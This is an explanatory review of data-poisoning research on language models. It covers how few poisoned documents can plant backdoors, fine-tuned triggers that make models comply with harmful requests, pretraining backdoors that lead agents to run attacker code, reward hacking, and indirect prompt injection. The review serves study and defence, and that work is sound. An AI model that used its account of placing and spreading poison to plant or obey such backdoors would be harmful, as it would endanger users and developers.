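# Data-Poisoning Risk for Frontier Language Models and the Governance of Training Data

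## What is data poisoning, and what makes up its risk?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker puts text where a developer is likely to collect it, and the model trained on the collected data then behaves, in some respect, as the attacker wants. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable because developers take much of their training text from the public web. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that almost anyone can add to that text.

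Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model could mean millions of documents. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. This finding sharply lowered the estimated cost of an attack, but cost is only one of the things the risk depends on.

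### From web page to chatbot

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Development starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. Many developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Raw pages contain menus, adverts and duplicates, so the next step is data curation. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes the usual order: software extracts the main text of each page, identifies the language, applies rules of thumb about quality and removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines add a classifier that scores how good a document looks, and some have a language model rewrite the text. Engineers designed these filters to remove junk, not to catch an adversary.

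The resulting corpus is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the science of AI risk, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A standard way to use a fixed amount of computation efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that researchers call Chinchilla-optimal. At that ratio, a model with 13 billion parameters is trained on about 260 billion tokens. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters, which is more than any team of people could read.

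Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a chatbot, or into an agent that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people or automatic checks score well. Most of this data comes from private sources, as *AI Integrity* (2026) notes, so outsiders can reach it less easily than the open web. However, Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather fine-tuning data through contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

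In the last stage, deployment, the developer connects the model to search, filters and other software, releases the system, and keeps updating it, often by further fine-tuning. Outsiders know little about how the leading companies carry out any of these stages, so researchers who study poisoning work mostly with open datasets and with models far smaller than frontier models (the most capable models at a given time).

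### An invented example

Suppose a prankster wants future chatbots to answer in rhyming verse whenever somebody mentions Lower Quillbury, a fictional village. The prankster puts up 1,000 web pages on which verse follows every mention of the village. The crawler misses some, the filters discard others, and 200 end up in a training corpus. The inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a web page reaches the final corpus, is 20% in this case.

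The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents in the training data, here 200. The poison rate is their share of the data, usually measured in tokens. If each poisoned page has 500 tokens and the corpus has a trillion, the rate is 100,000 divided by a trillion, or 0.00001%. If the developer's next corpus is twice as large and includes the same 200 pages, the count stays the same and the rate halves. Corpora keep growing, so it matters a great deal whether the attack's success depends on the count or the rate.

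If the model learns the pattern, it has a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is the word, string or situation that sets off the behaviour (the village's name), and the payload is what the model then does (the verse). The model answers questions about anything else in ordinary prose, so routine tests would probably miss the backdoor. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. If the prankster had filled the pages with praise for an invented brand of tea, the model might have come to recommend the tea to everyone.

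To measure a backdoor, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. This rate depends on the number of tries per test. A model that shows the behaviour on 5% of single tries will show it at least once in 32 independent tries about 81% of the time. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, use the best of 32 tries as their main measure, arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is a fair measure of what a patient attacker could achieve, but it is not comparable with a single-try rate.

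### Manipulation at the time of use

An attacker who wants a chatbot to repeat a falsehood may not need to tamper with its training. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches web pages or documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. If the search returns a page the attacker planted, that page can supply the false answer. A page can also carry hidden instructions, which the model may follow because it receives data and instructions through the same channel. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning from prompt injection by whether the attacker controls the training data or the outside material that a finished model reads while in use.

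News reports and even technical surveys often use one name for all of this. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, lists under data poisoning an attack called PoisonedRAG, which succeeds more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question. That figure isn't comparable to 250 training documents, because the five only have to come up in a search and they affect only one question. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, August 2026) described online groups "poisoning" language models and gave as its example a DuckDuckGo AI search summary that falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries normally draw on pages fetched for the query, so the error more likely came from retrieval, and the case is weak evidence about training data.

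The difference matters most for the remedy. A search company can remove a bad page from its index, and the false answer should disappear too. But a behaviour learned in pretraining is stored in the model's parameters, so it remains after the page is gone, and the developer may have to retrain the model.

An attacker can combine the two routes by planting a backdoor during training and supplying its trigger when the model is in use. If the trigger is a rare string that no user would ever type, the attacker has to put it where the deployed model will read it, for instance on a web page that an agent will visit. Hu and colleagues tested triggers of this kind, and also ordinary text that could already be in a victim's own files, which the attacker would not need to supply.

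### What attackers want

The crudest aim is to break the model's output. Souly and colleagues used gibberish as the payload in their largest experiments, partly because experimenters can measure it directly on a pretrained model, while many other payloads show up reliably only after fine-tuning. Some people might want such an attack. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, gives the example of someone embedding the trigger in websites so that models become useless when they retrieve those pages.

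A subtler attacker uses the model to reach its users. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that favoured one company, such as a carmaker, over a rival, then checked which company the models gave a higher probability as the answer. This attack uses no trigger. A single biased answer looks like an opinion and does little damage, so any harm comes from the number of people who read such answers.

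A backdoor can also make an assistant comply with dangerous requests it was trained to refuse, as long as the user knows the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted such a backdoor in an existing model of 8 billion parameters, but they did it by poisoning the fine-tuning data, which an outsider would find harder to reach than the web.

The most direct harm would come from an attacker making an agent take harmful actions. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining that led a command-line agent to download and run a program the attacker chose. They trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then post-trained them on clean data. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned and the more effective kind of trigger was used, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts.

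Evidence that poisoning can achieve one aim is not enough to show that it can achieve another. According to Anthropic, earlier research found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that the 250-document result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

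### The risk as a chain

For an attack to do damage, several things have to happen in turn. Someone tries. The text gets into the corpus, the model learns the behaviour, and the behaviour survives post-training. Nobody finds it in time, and it does harm. Vassilev and colleagues define risk in general as a measure of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. For poisoning, one can write that as

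Risk = P(attempt) × P(included | attempt) × P(learned | included) × P(survives | learned) × P(not found | survives) × expected harm

where the upright bar means "given", and each probability also takes for granted the steps before it. The expression holds for one kind of attacker with one aim against one model, and a full estimate would add up many of these. Expected harm has to allow for the chance that the trigger ever appears in use.

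If the five probabilities were, for illustration, 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, the chance that a working backdoor goes unnoticed would be their product, about 1.4%. If new research showed that the model was certain to learn the behaviour, the third factor would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the total to 2.7%, which is the most that a change in this factor alone could produce. If the developer's filters let no poisoned data through, the total would be zero whatever the other factors were.

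Nobody outside the leading companies could supply the real values for a frontier model, but every link has some basis in fact. Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit posts from 25 communities and identified 3,312 actions against AI systems, such as blocking crawlers or disguising images. In the communities devoted to arguing about AI, 4.6% of the actions involved data poisoning. The researchers also traced the output of three tools that feed junk or subtly wrong text to crawlers. They found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. These tools aim to waste crawlers' time or spoil training in general, not to install a chosen trigger and payload. *AI Integrity* cites a closer case, in which a person known as "Pliny the Liberator" planted a backdoor in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing text in public code repositories.

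Most experiments cover only part of the chain. Souly and colleagues started with the poison already in the data and did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues tested that, but also assumed the poison was already in the data. Graf and colleagues studied inclusion, and they express its probability as the product of the chances that an attacker can write on a page, that the crawler and text extraction capture the attacker's text, and that the filters keep it.

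Multiplying the best figure from each study would be a mistake because the links depend on one another and on the attacker's aim. For example, when Graf and colleagues automatically rewrote poisoned text, the rewriting removed the signal from nonsense-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. An attacker may also have to make the poison less potent to get it past the filters. The following sections examine each link separately.

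### What "reassessing downward" can mean

The effort an attack takes depends on both the poison count and the inclusion probability. An attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the corpus, each with inclusion probability *p*, must try to place about *n*/*p* of them, as Graf and colleagues set out. For the prankster, that was 200 divided by 0.2, or 1,000 pages. The October 2025 experiments lowered the estimate of the *n* needed for one simple kind of behaviour but did not change the estimate of *p*.

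How much a lower estimate of the number of documents an attack needs should raise the estimate of risk depends on what was holding attackers back. Suppose an attacker can place 1,000 pages, half of which reach the corpus. Those 500 pages are far too few if the attack needs a million documents, but more than enough if it needs 250. The number required was this attacker's obstacle, so a lower number means a higher risk. More people might also try once they know how few documents they need. Now suppose the developer trains only on sources it has vetted, and the attacker cannot get a single page in. Lowering the requirement from a million documents to 250, or even to one, would not help this attacker, so the estimate of risk should hardly change.

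The estimate of a risk can also change while the risk itself stays the same. Models trained in 2024 did not become easier to poison when the paper came out. If they were vulnerable, they had been all along, and earlier estimates of the risk were too low. Publication can change the risk to later models, because both attackers and defenders read the paper.

Researchers disagree about which obstacle matters most in practice, even when they worked on the same experiments. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger corpus offers more places to insert text while the number of documents needed stays nearly constant. Anthropic's account of the work adds that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any text included, since anyone who could guarantee that one web page was included could always have made that page longer.

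## How many poisoned documents does it take?

Until late 2025, researchers who studied the poisoning of pretraining data usually expressed the size of an attack as a poison rate, with 0.1% a typical figure. Zhang (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested four kinds of attack on models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. At a rate of 0.1%, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training.

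If an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the practical risk falls as models grow, because larger models are trained on larger corpora. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a poison rate of 0.1% comes to 15 billion tokens. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so the attacker would have to get about 9 million documents of that length into the corpus.

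By contrast, 250 documents of the same length contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares the two measures for the four model sizes in the 2025 study and for the 15-trillion-token corpus.

| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
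| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Hypothetical larger model | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

The drop from 9 million to 250 documents is dramatic partly because of the figures being compared. Zhang also found that a simple attack that makes the model produce gibberish survived post-training at a poisoning rate of only 0.001%. That is about 89,000 documents in the 15-trillion-token corpus and about 1,550 in the corpus of the 13-billion-parameter model. For a gibberish attack on that model, 250 documents is about a sixth of the earlier figure. The gap becomes enormous only for much larger corpora, and only if the number of documents needed stays constant at that scale.

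Earlier experiments could not have shown whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that the 0.1% study trained models of every size on the same amount of data. A fixed percentage was therefore also a fixed number of documents, so either one could explain a result that held across model sizes.

### The main experiment

To separate the two, Souly and colleagues held the poison count fixed and let the amount of clean data grow with the model. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on a Chinchilla-optimal corpus, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained versions on half and double that amount of data. The eight combinations of model and corpus, each with three poison counts, made 24 configurations. They trained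 each configuration three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the corpus.

They measured the effect with perplexity, a standard gauge of how improbable a text is according to a language model. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives the *i*-th token the probability *p*ᵢ, then

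perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text. Random tokens have higher perplexity than fluent prose. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by that point the text had noticeably deteriorated. Because this measure is an average rather than an attack success rate, it does not show how many of the 300 continuations deteriorated.

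One hundred poisoned documents failed at every model size, but with 250, models of every size passed the threshold, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

Anthropic's published charts show some variation behind this uniform outcome. With 250 documents, perplexity rose last in the smallest model and ended about 240 higher, compared with roughly 400 to 520 higher in the other three. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 in all four. The extra documents made the effect on the smallest model similar to the effect on the others, but did not make the larger models' output more garbled.

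The charts also suggest that the number needed to plant this behaviour is probably between 100 and 200. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb 20% to 25% of the way through training, when the models had processed about 100 to 125 of them. In the runs with 250, the climb began 45% to 75% of the way through, after about 110 to 190. The researchers trained no models with a total between 100 and 250, so 250 is the smallest total that worked but not necessarily the minimum.

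In the comparison across sizes, the larger models had more clean data, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. Dilution might therefore have weakened the attack while faster learning made up for it. The runs with half and double the data help separate these effects because they vary the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. In those runs, perplexity rose sharply after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean data. This is good evidence that dilution matters little, although it covers only a fourfold range and models of at most 2 billion parameters.

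### Changing the behaviour and the mixture

Gibberish is easy to teach because the model's normal output only has to break down. To test a more specific change, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Training dozens more models from scratch would have been expensive, so they used Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published saved copies from many points in its training. They resumed training from halfway through the original run and continued for up to 300 steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of 1,024 examples and then adjusts its parameters once. The researchers could report a true attack success rate because they could check whether the output changed language after the trigger.

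The researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many examples in a batch were poisoned and how often poisoned batches appeared. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, even though some had seen far more clean text.

Very dense batches were the exception. The researchers tried batches that were 10%, 25% and 50% poison, and the denser ones required more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. They suspect that poison has to appear in a certain number of separate updates, which would mean that packing many poisoned examples into one update wastes some of them.

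A related test used batches that contained only poisoned examples. The attack needed about four of these batches, or roughly 4,000 examples, to reach a high success rate, whether the model had previously trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. In these experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as clean data grows, for a given behaviour and a given way of mixing in the poison. The number here was far above 250, so there is no reason to treat 250 as a constant.

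The density result also complicates Anthropic's argument that an attacker with one guaranteed web page could always have made the page longer. If separate updates matter, one very long page may be less effective than the same text spread over many pages. But a training pipeline may cut a long page into pieces and shuffle them. Souly and colleagues did not compare long documents with short ones, so their experiments don't settle the question.

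The German backdoor faded slowly when the researchers continued training on clean data alone. They followed three backdoors for at least 1,700 further steps. All three started with a success rate close to 100% but weakened at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. One weakened faster than another at first but had the higher success rate of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers did not try to draw a general rule from three cases. In a separate run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before.

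Further training on clean data also made the backdoor more specific to its trigger, which would help an attacker. Immediately after poisoning, a phrase that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set off the German text, but this became rare after some clean training. Poisoned text that enters early in training may therefore leave a weaker backdoor, but one that testers are less likely to find by accident. Ordinary capability tests would not help them much either, since a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks.

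### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Each poisoned example contained a harmful request, the trigger and a compliant answer. An equal number of examples showed a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger, and the rest were harmless instructions.

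The researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and ran each setting five times. The attack's success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed as the clean data increased. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests. The researchers could not establish why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model. The German backdoor, which they also planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo, passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

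They fitted a curve to these last results:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

where *n* is the number of examples in the dataset and *b* is the number of poisoned ones. To keep the success rate the same as the dataset grows, *b* has to rise only with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. On this curve, a dataset 100 times larger calls for fewer than a dozen extra poisoned examples. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the curve is a summary of the range they tested and a poor basis for forecasts.

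Some training settings mattered far more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. When the researchers raised it sixteenfold in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered in Llama, where poison worked best when spread evenly through the dataset. Poison at the beginning was mostly ineffective because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked if there was enough of it, unless the learning rate had shrunk by then, as it does in many training schedules.

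An outside attacker controls neither setting. The main pretraining experiments scattered the poison evenly. That is a reasonable assumption for shuffled web data, but it also favoured the attacker most in the fine-tuning tests. If a developer trains on different sources in different phases, the arrangement could be less favourable to the attacker.

### When 250 is not enough

Other researchers have since needed more poisoned examples to plant more damaging behaviours. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent to steal login credentials. They again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when poisoned examples made up nearly half of the data.

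Hu and colleagues ran the closest test for pretraining, using a backdoor that makes a command-line agent download and run a program. Their main experiments used a poison rate of 0.1%, but they also trained several models with smaller, fixed numbers of poisoned documents. The table gives the results after full post-training when the trigger is a rare string. Each figure is the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

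| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the other kind of trigger, an ordinary-looking file path, 250 documents gave 0.0% at all three model sizes. The same number of documents reliably produced gibberish in much larger models, but here it left no measurable trace of the behaviour in the finished agent. The model may never have learned the behaviour, or it may have learned it in pretraining and lost it in post-training.

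It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed for this backdoor is nearly constant across model sizes. With 50,000 documents, the middle-sized model issued the command far more often than either the smaller or the larger one, which a constant-count rule would not predict. However, each figure in the table comes from a single training run, and results vary widely between runs. When Hu and colleagues trained the largest model three times at a 0.1% poison rate, the same measure ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. Establishing a rule for agentic backdoors would require many more runs at fixed document counts.

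Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer only in German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists without the trigger, it answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present. Some minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary.

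Share does matter when the aim is to make a model worse in general, with no trigger at all. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data of small models and compared them with clean models trained in the same way. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on ordinary text, Δ, and found that it followed an approximate power law:

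Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

where ε is the poison rate, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Under this law, a fixed number of junk documents does less damage as the corpus grows, because its share shrinks. People who feed nonsense to crawlers in the hope of spoiling models wholesale therefore face something like the old percentage rule. The near-constant count applies to backdoors, where the model can learn a narrow response to a rare trigger and leave the rest of its behaviour alone.

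### The tested range and the "any size" headline

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they leave several questions open, including whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would persist through realistic post-training. In a small simulation, they trained the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, which cut the success rate of the German backdoor almost to zero. This is encouraging for developers, but those examples directly countered the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot count on having examples that counter it.

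The researchers also say that they tested only a narrow subset of possible backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. The results for agents suggest that at least some do, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show how much more data it takes to make a model produce a harmful command than gibberish.

Finally, the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and a 15-trillion-token corpus is about 58 times the size of that model's training corpus. Anthropic acknowledges it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

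Some of the public statements were less careful. Anthropic titled its post "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size". Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned* quoted that title and complained that people were sharing the post as proof that language models are fundamentally flawed. Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the study, said on their Oxford research group's website that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The Independent quoted two of the other researchers, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute, saying much the same.

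Taken literally, these statements cover models that the researchers never trained. The UK AI Security Institute wrote, more accurately, that a small number of documents could poison "every model we tested". Despite its broad title, Anthropic's post limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects in its own experimental setup. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers stressed that a backdoor that only produces gibberish is unlikely to pose a significant risk in frontier models.

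## Why would the number of poisoned documents matter more than their share?

Souly and colleagues showed that, within the range they tested, the number of poisoned documents determines whether a backdoor takes hold, but they did not show why. One explanation, supported by fine-tuning experiments, is that clean text never contradicts what a model learns about a rare trigger from the poisoned documents. Another explanation, still a conjecture, is that a model needs a certain number of separate training updates on poisoned documents. A third possibility is that larger models make up for dilution by learning more from each example. They do seem to learn faster, but there is little evidence that this keeps the required number of poisoned documents constant.

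### Clean text does not contradict a rare trigger

In the prankster's 200 pages, verse follows every mention of Lower Quillbury. A million more pages about other subjects teach the model to write prose about those subjects, but they provide no evidence against the planted association because none of them shows the village's name followed by prose.

A small regression makes the argument precise. A regression predicts an outcome by adding up weighted features. Let the outcome be 1 for a poisoned example, which shows the planted behaviour, and 0 for a clean one. Every example has a "task" feature, which stands for whatever poisoned and clean examples have in common. Only the poisoned ones have the trigger feature. With *P* poisoned and *N* clean examples, the fit chooses a task weight *u* and a trigger weight *v* that minimise

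*P*(1 − *u* − *v*)² + *N**u*² + λ(*u*² + *v*²)

The first two terms are the errors on poisoned and clean examples, and the last is a penalty that keeps the weights small. The solution is

*v* = 1 / (1 + λ/*P* + λ/(λ + *N*)), and *u* = λ*v*/(λ + *N*)

The table gives the weights for 250 poisoned examples and a penalty of λ = 50. The last column shows the same fit for poison without a trigger.

| Clean examples | Task weight | Trigger weight | Task weight if the poison has no trigger |
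|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 250 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 25,000 | 0.002 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 2,500,000 | 0.00002 | 0.83 | 0.0001 |

Without clean examples, nothing distinguishes the task feature from the trigger feature, so they split the weight. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, so adding them pushes the task weight towards zero and raises the trigger weight to a ceiling of *P*/(*P* + λ), which depends only on the number of poisoned documents, *P*. If the poison has no trigger, its whole effect has to go through the task weight. With *N* clean documents, that weight is *P*/(*P* + *N* + λ), or roughly the poison's share of the data.

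The count rule holds here only because the penalty stays the same size as the data grows. If the penalty grew in proportion to the data, the ceiling would depend on the share again. Real training has no exact counterpart to λ, but the German backdoor faded slowly under clean training, so something does weaken the association. The regression therefore shows how a count rule can arise, but not that language models must follow one.

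More elaborate theory also explains this only in part. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove that, for linear classifiers fitted by squared error, a trigger works best in the direction in which clean data varies least, because little in the clean data opposes it there. They found the same pattern in an image-recognition network. A string that appears in no clean document is the extreme case, because clean data does not vary at all in that direction.

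In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) try to explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. They calculate how strong a trigger must be to backdoor a single artificial neuron when poison makes up a share π of one class of examples. If the neuron's features are fixed, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can adapt a feature to the trigger, as modern networks can, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4). In that case, cutting the share by a factor of 10,000 requires a trigger 10 times stronger, rather than 100 times. This helps explain why small shares can work, but a trigger of a given strength still requires a fixed share, so under this formula the number of poisoned documents needed would grow with the dataset.

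The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. Afterward, 19% to 25% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning that another language model rated them as broadly harmful or ill-intentioned. Adding 30,000 clean examples reduced this to 3% to 6%, about the same as the original model's rate. The researchers then attached a trigger to the poisoned examples and added the same amount of clean data. The share of misaligned answers was 49% to 54% when the trigger was present and 3% to 5% when it was absent.

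That trigger was an instruction to be malicious, which may have made the link unusually easy to learn. But when the researchers used an arbitrary tag instead, with 6,000 poisoned examples, they still got 39% to 44%. The clean data removed the general shift in behaviour but left the triggered shift in place, as the regression predicts.

In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, Pallakonda and colleagues likewise found that harmless data kept their backdoor tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed therefore benefits from having some harmless data alongside the poison.

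The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the trigger, and it can be far too large to be practical even if it stays constant as clean data grows. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes triggers made of up to ten strings, all of which have to be present. With nine strings, some runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples, and with ten, most runs failed.

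### When clean data makes poison stronger

In the table, the trigger weight nearly doubles as clean data is added. Clarke and colleagues found a much larger effect of this kind in real models. They named it homeopathic learning, in which poison that does little by itself creates a backdoor when mixed with similar clean data that lacks the trigger. One example is the model that learned to answer in German from lists of numbers. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and even 20 times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4% German answers. When the researchers held the total at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 59% with 30% poison and disappeared when the data was all poison or all clean.

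Another experiment, closer to a real safety practice, involves reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly. Some researchers train on such examples with an "inoculation prompt", an instruction that openly asks for the gaming. They hope the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent.

When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 poisoned examples, 7% of its answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4% for the untrained model. When they replaced 80% of the poisoned examples with ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 16%, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed at about 4%. These are the highest rates each run reached, averaged over three runs.

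The effect also appeared in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers marked 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and labelled them all as 7. When they put the patch on other digits, the network called 10% of them a 7. That share rose to 60% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, but fell to 6% when they instead added 9,000 images of other digits. The extra data therefore strengthened the attack only when it showed the same digits without the patch.

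To explain this, they use the regression above with two changes. The trigger is only a name or a short phrase, so they assume the model represents it more faintly than the task, which means that the penalty weighs on it more heavily. They also allow the clean data to resemble the poison to a degree *q*, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The share of the planted trait that the model attributes to the trigger is then

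*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

where *a* and *c* are the penalties on the task and the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, and no amount of clean data can take it above 77%. With 250 poisoned examples, the ceiling is 14%. Clean data can help the poison reach its ceiling, but the poison count sets the ceiling.

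Several test results fit this account. When the researchers removed the trigger names from all the number lists, German answers fell to zero in all nine settings, including some that had exceeded 90%. Less similar clean data had a weaker effect. In the reward-hacking experiment, mixing in general instructions led to 10% misaligned answers, and mixing in mathematics problems led to 6%. The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model's internal activity in the direction associated with German. Poison alone moved it slightly, whether or not the trigger was present. The mixture of poison and clean data moved it about six times as far when the trigger was present and hardly at all otherwise.

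The regression leaves some results unexplained. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data, which the formula rules out. More clean data also weakened the backdoor again once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. If that limit applied to pretraining, the 250-document attack on the 13-billion-parameter model should have failed, because averaging one poisoned document per batch would have required batches of about a billion tokens. Pretraining may work differently. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a summary of the work, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) limit the finding to small models fine-tuned on datasets they constructed.

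### Learning may take a number of separate updates

Based on their results for dense batches, Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples to learn a backdoor. The training program averages the corrections from all the examples in a batch before it updates the model, so when half of a 1,024-example batch is poisoned, 512 poisoned examples contribute to a single update. The same 512 examples would contribute to five updates if they were spread over batches that are 10% poisoned, and each update would build on the one before.

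If this is right, the number of poisoned documents matters because it approximates the number of poisoned updates. In a huge, shuffled corpus, two poisoned documents rarely land in the same batch, so 250 of them produce about 250 poisoned updates however much clean text separates them. The hypothesis does not explain why the clean updates in between fail to undo the learning, so it also needs something like the argument about rare triggers.

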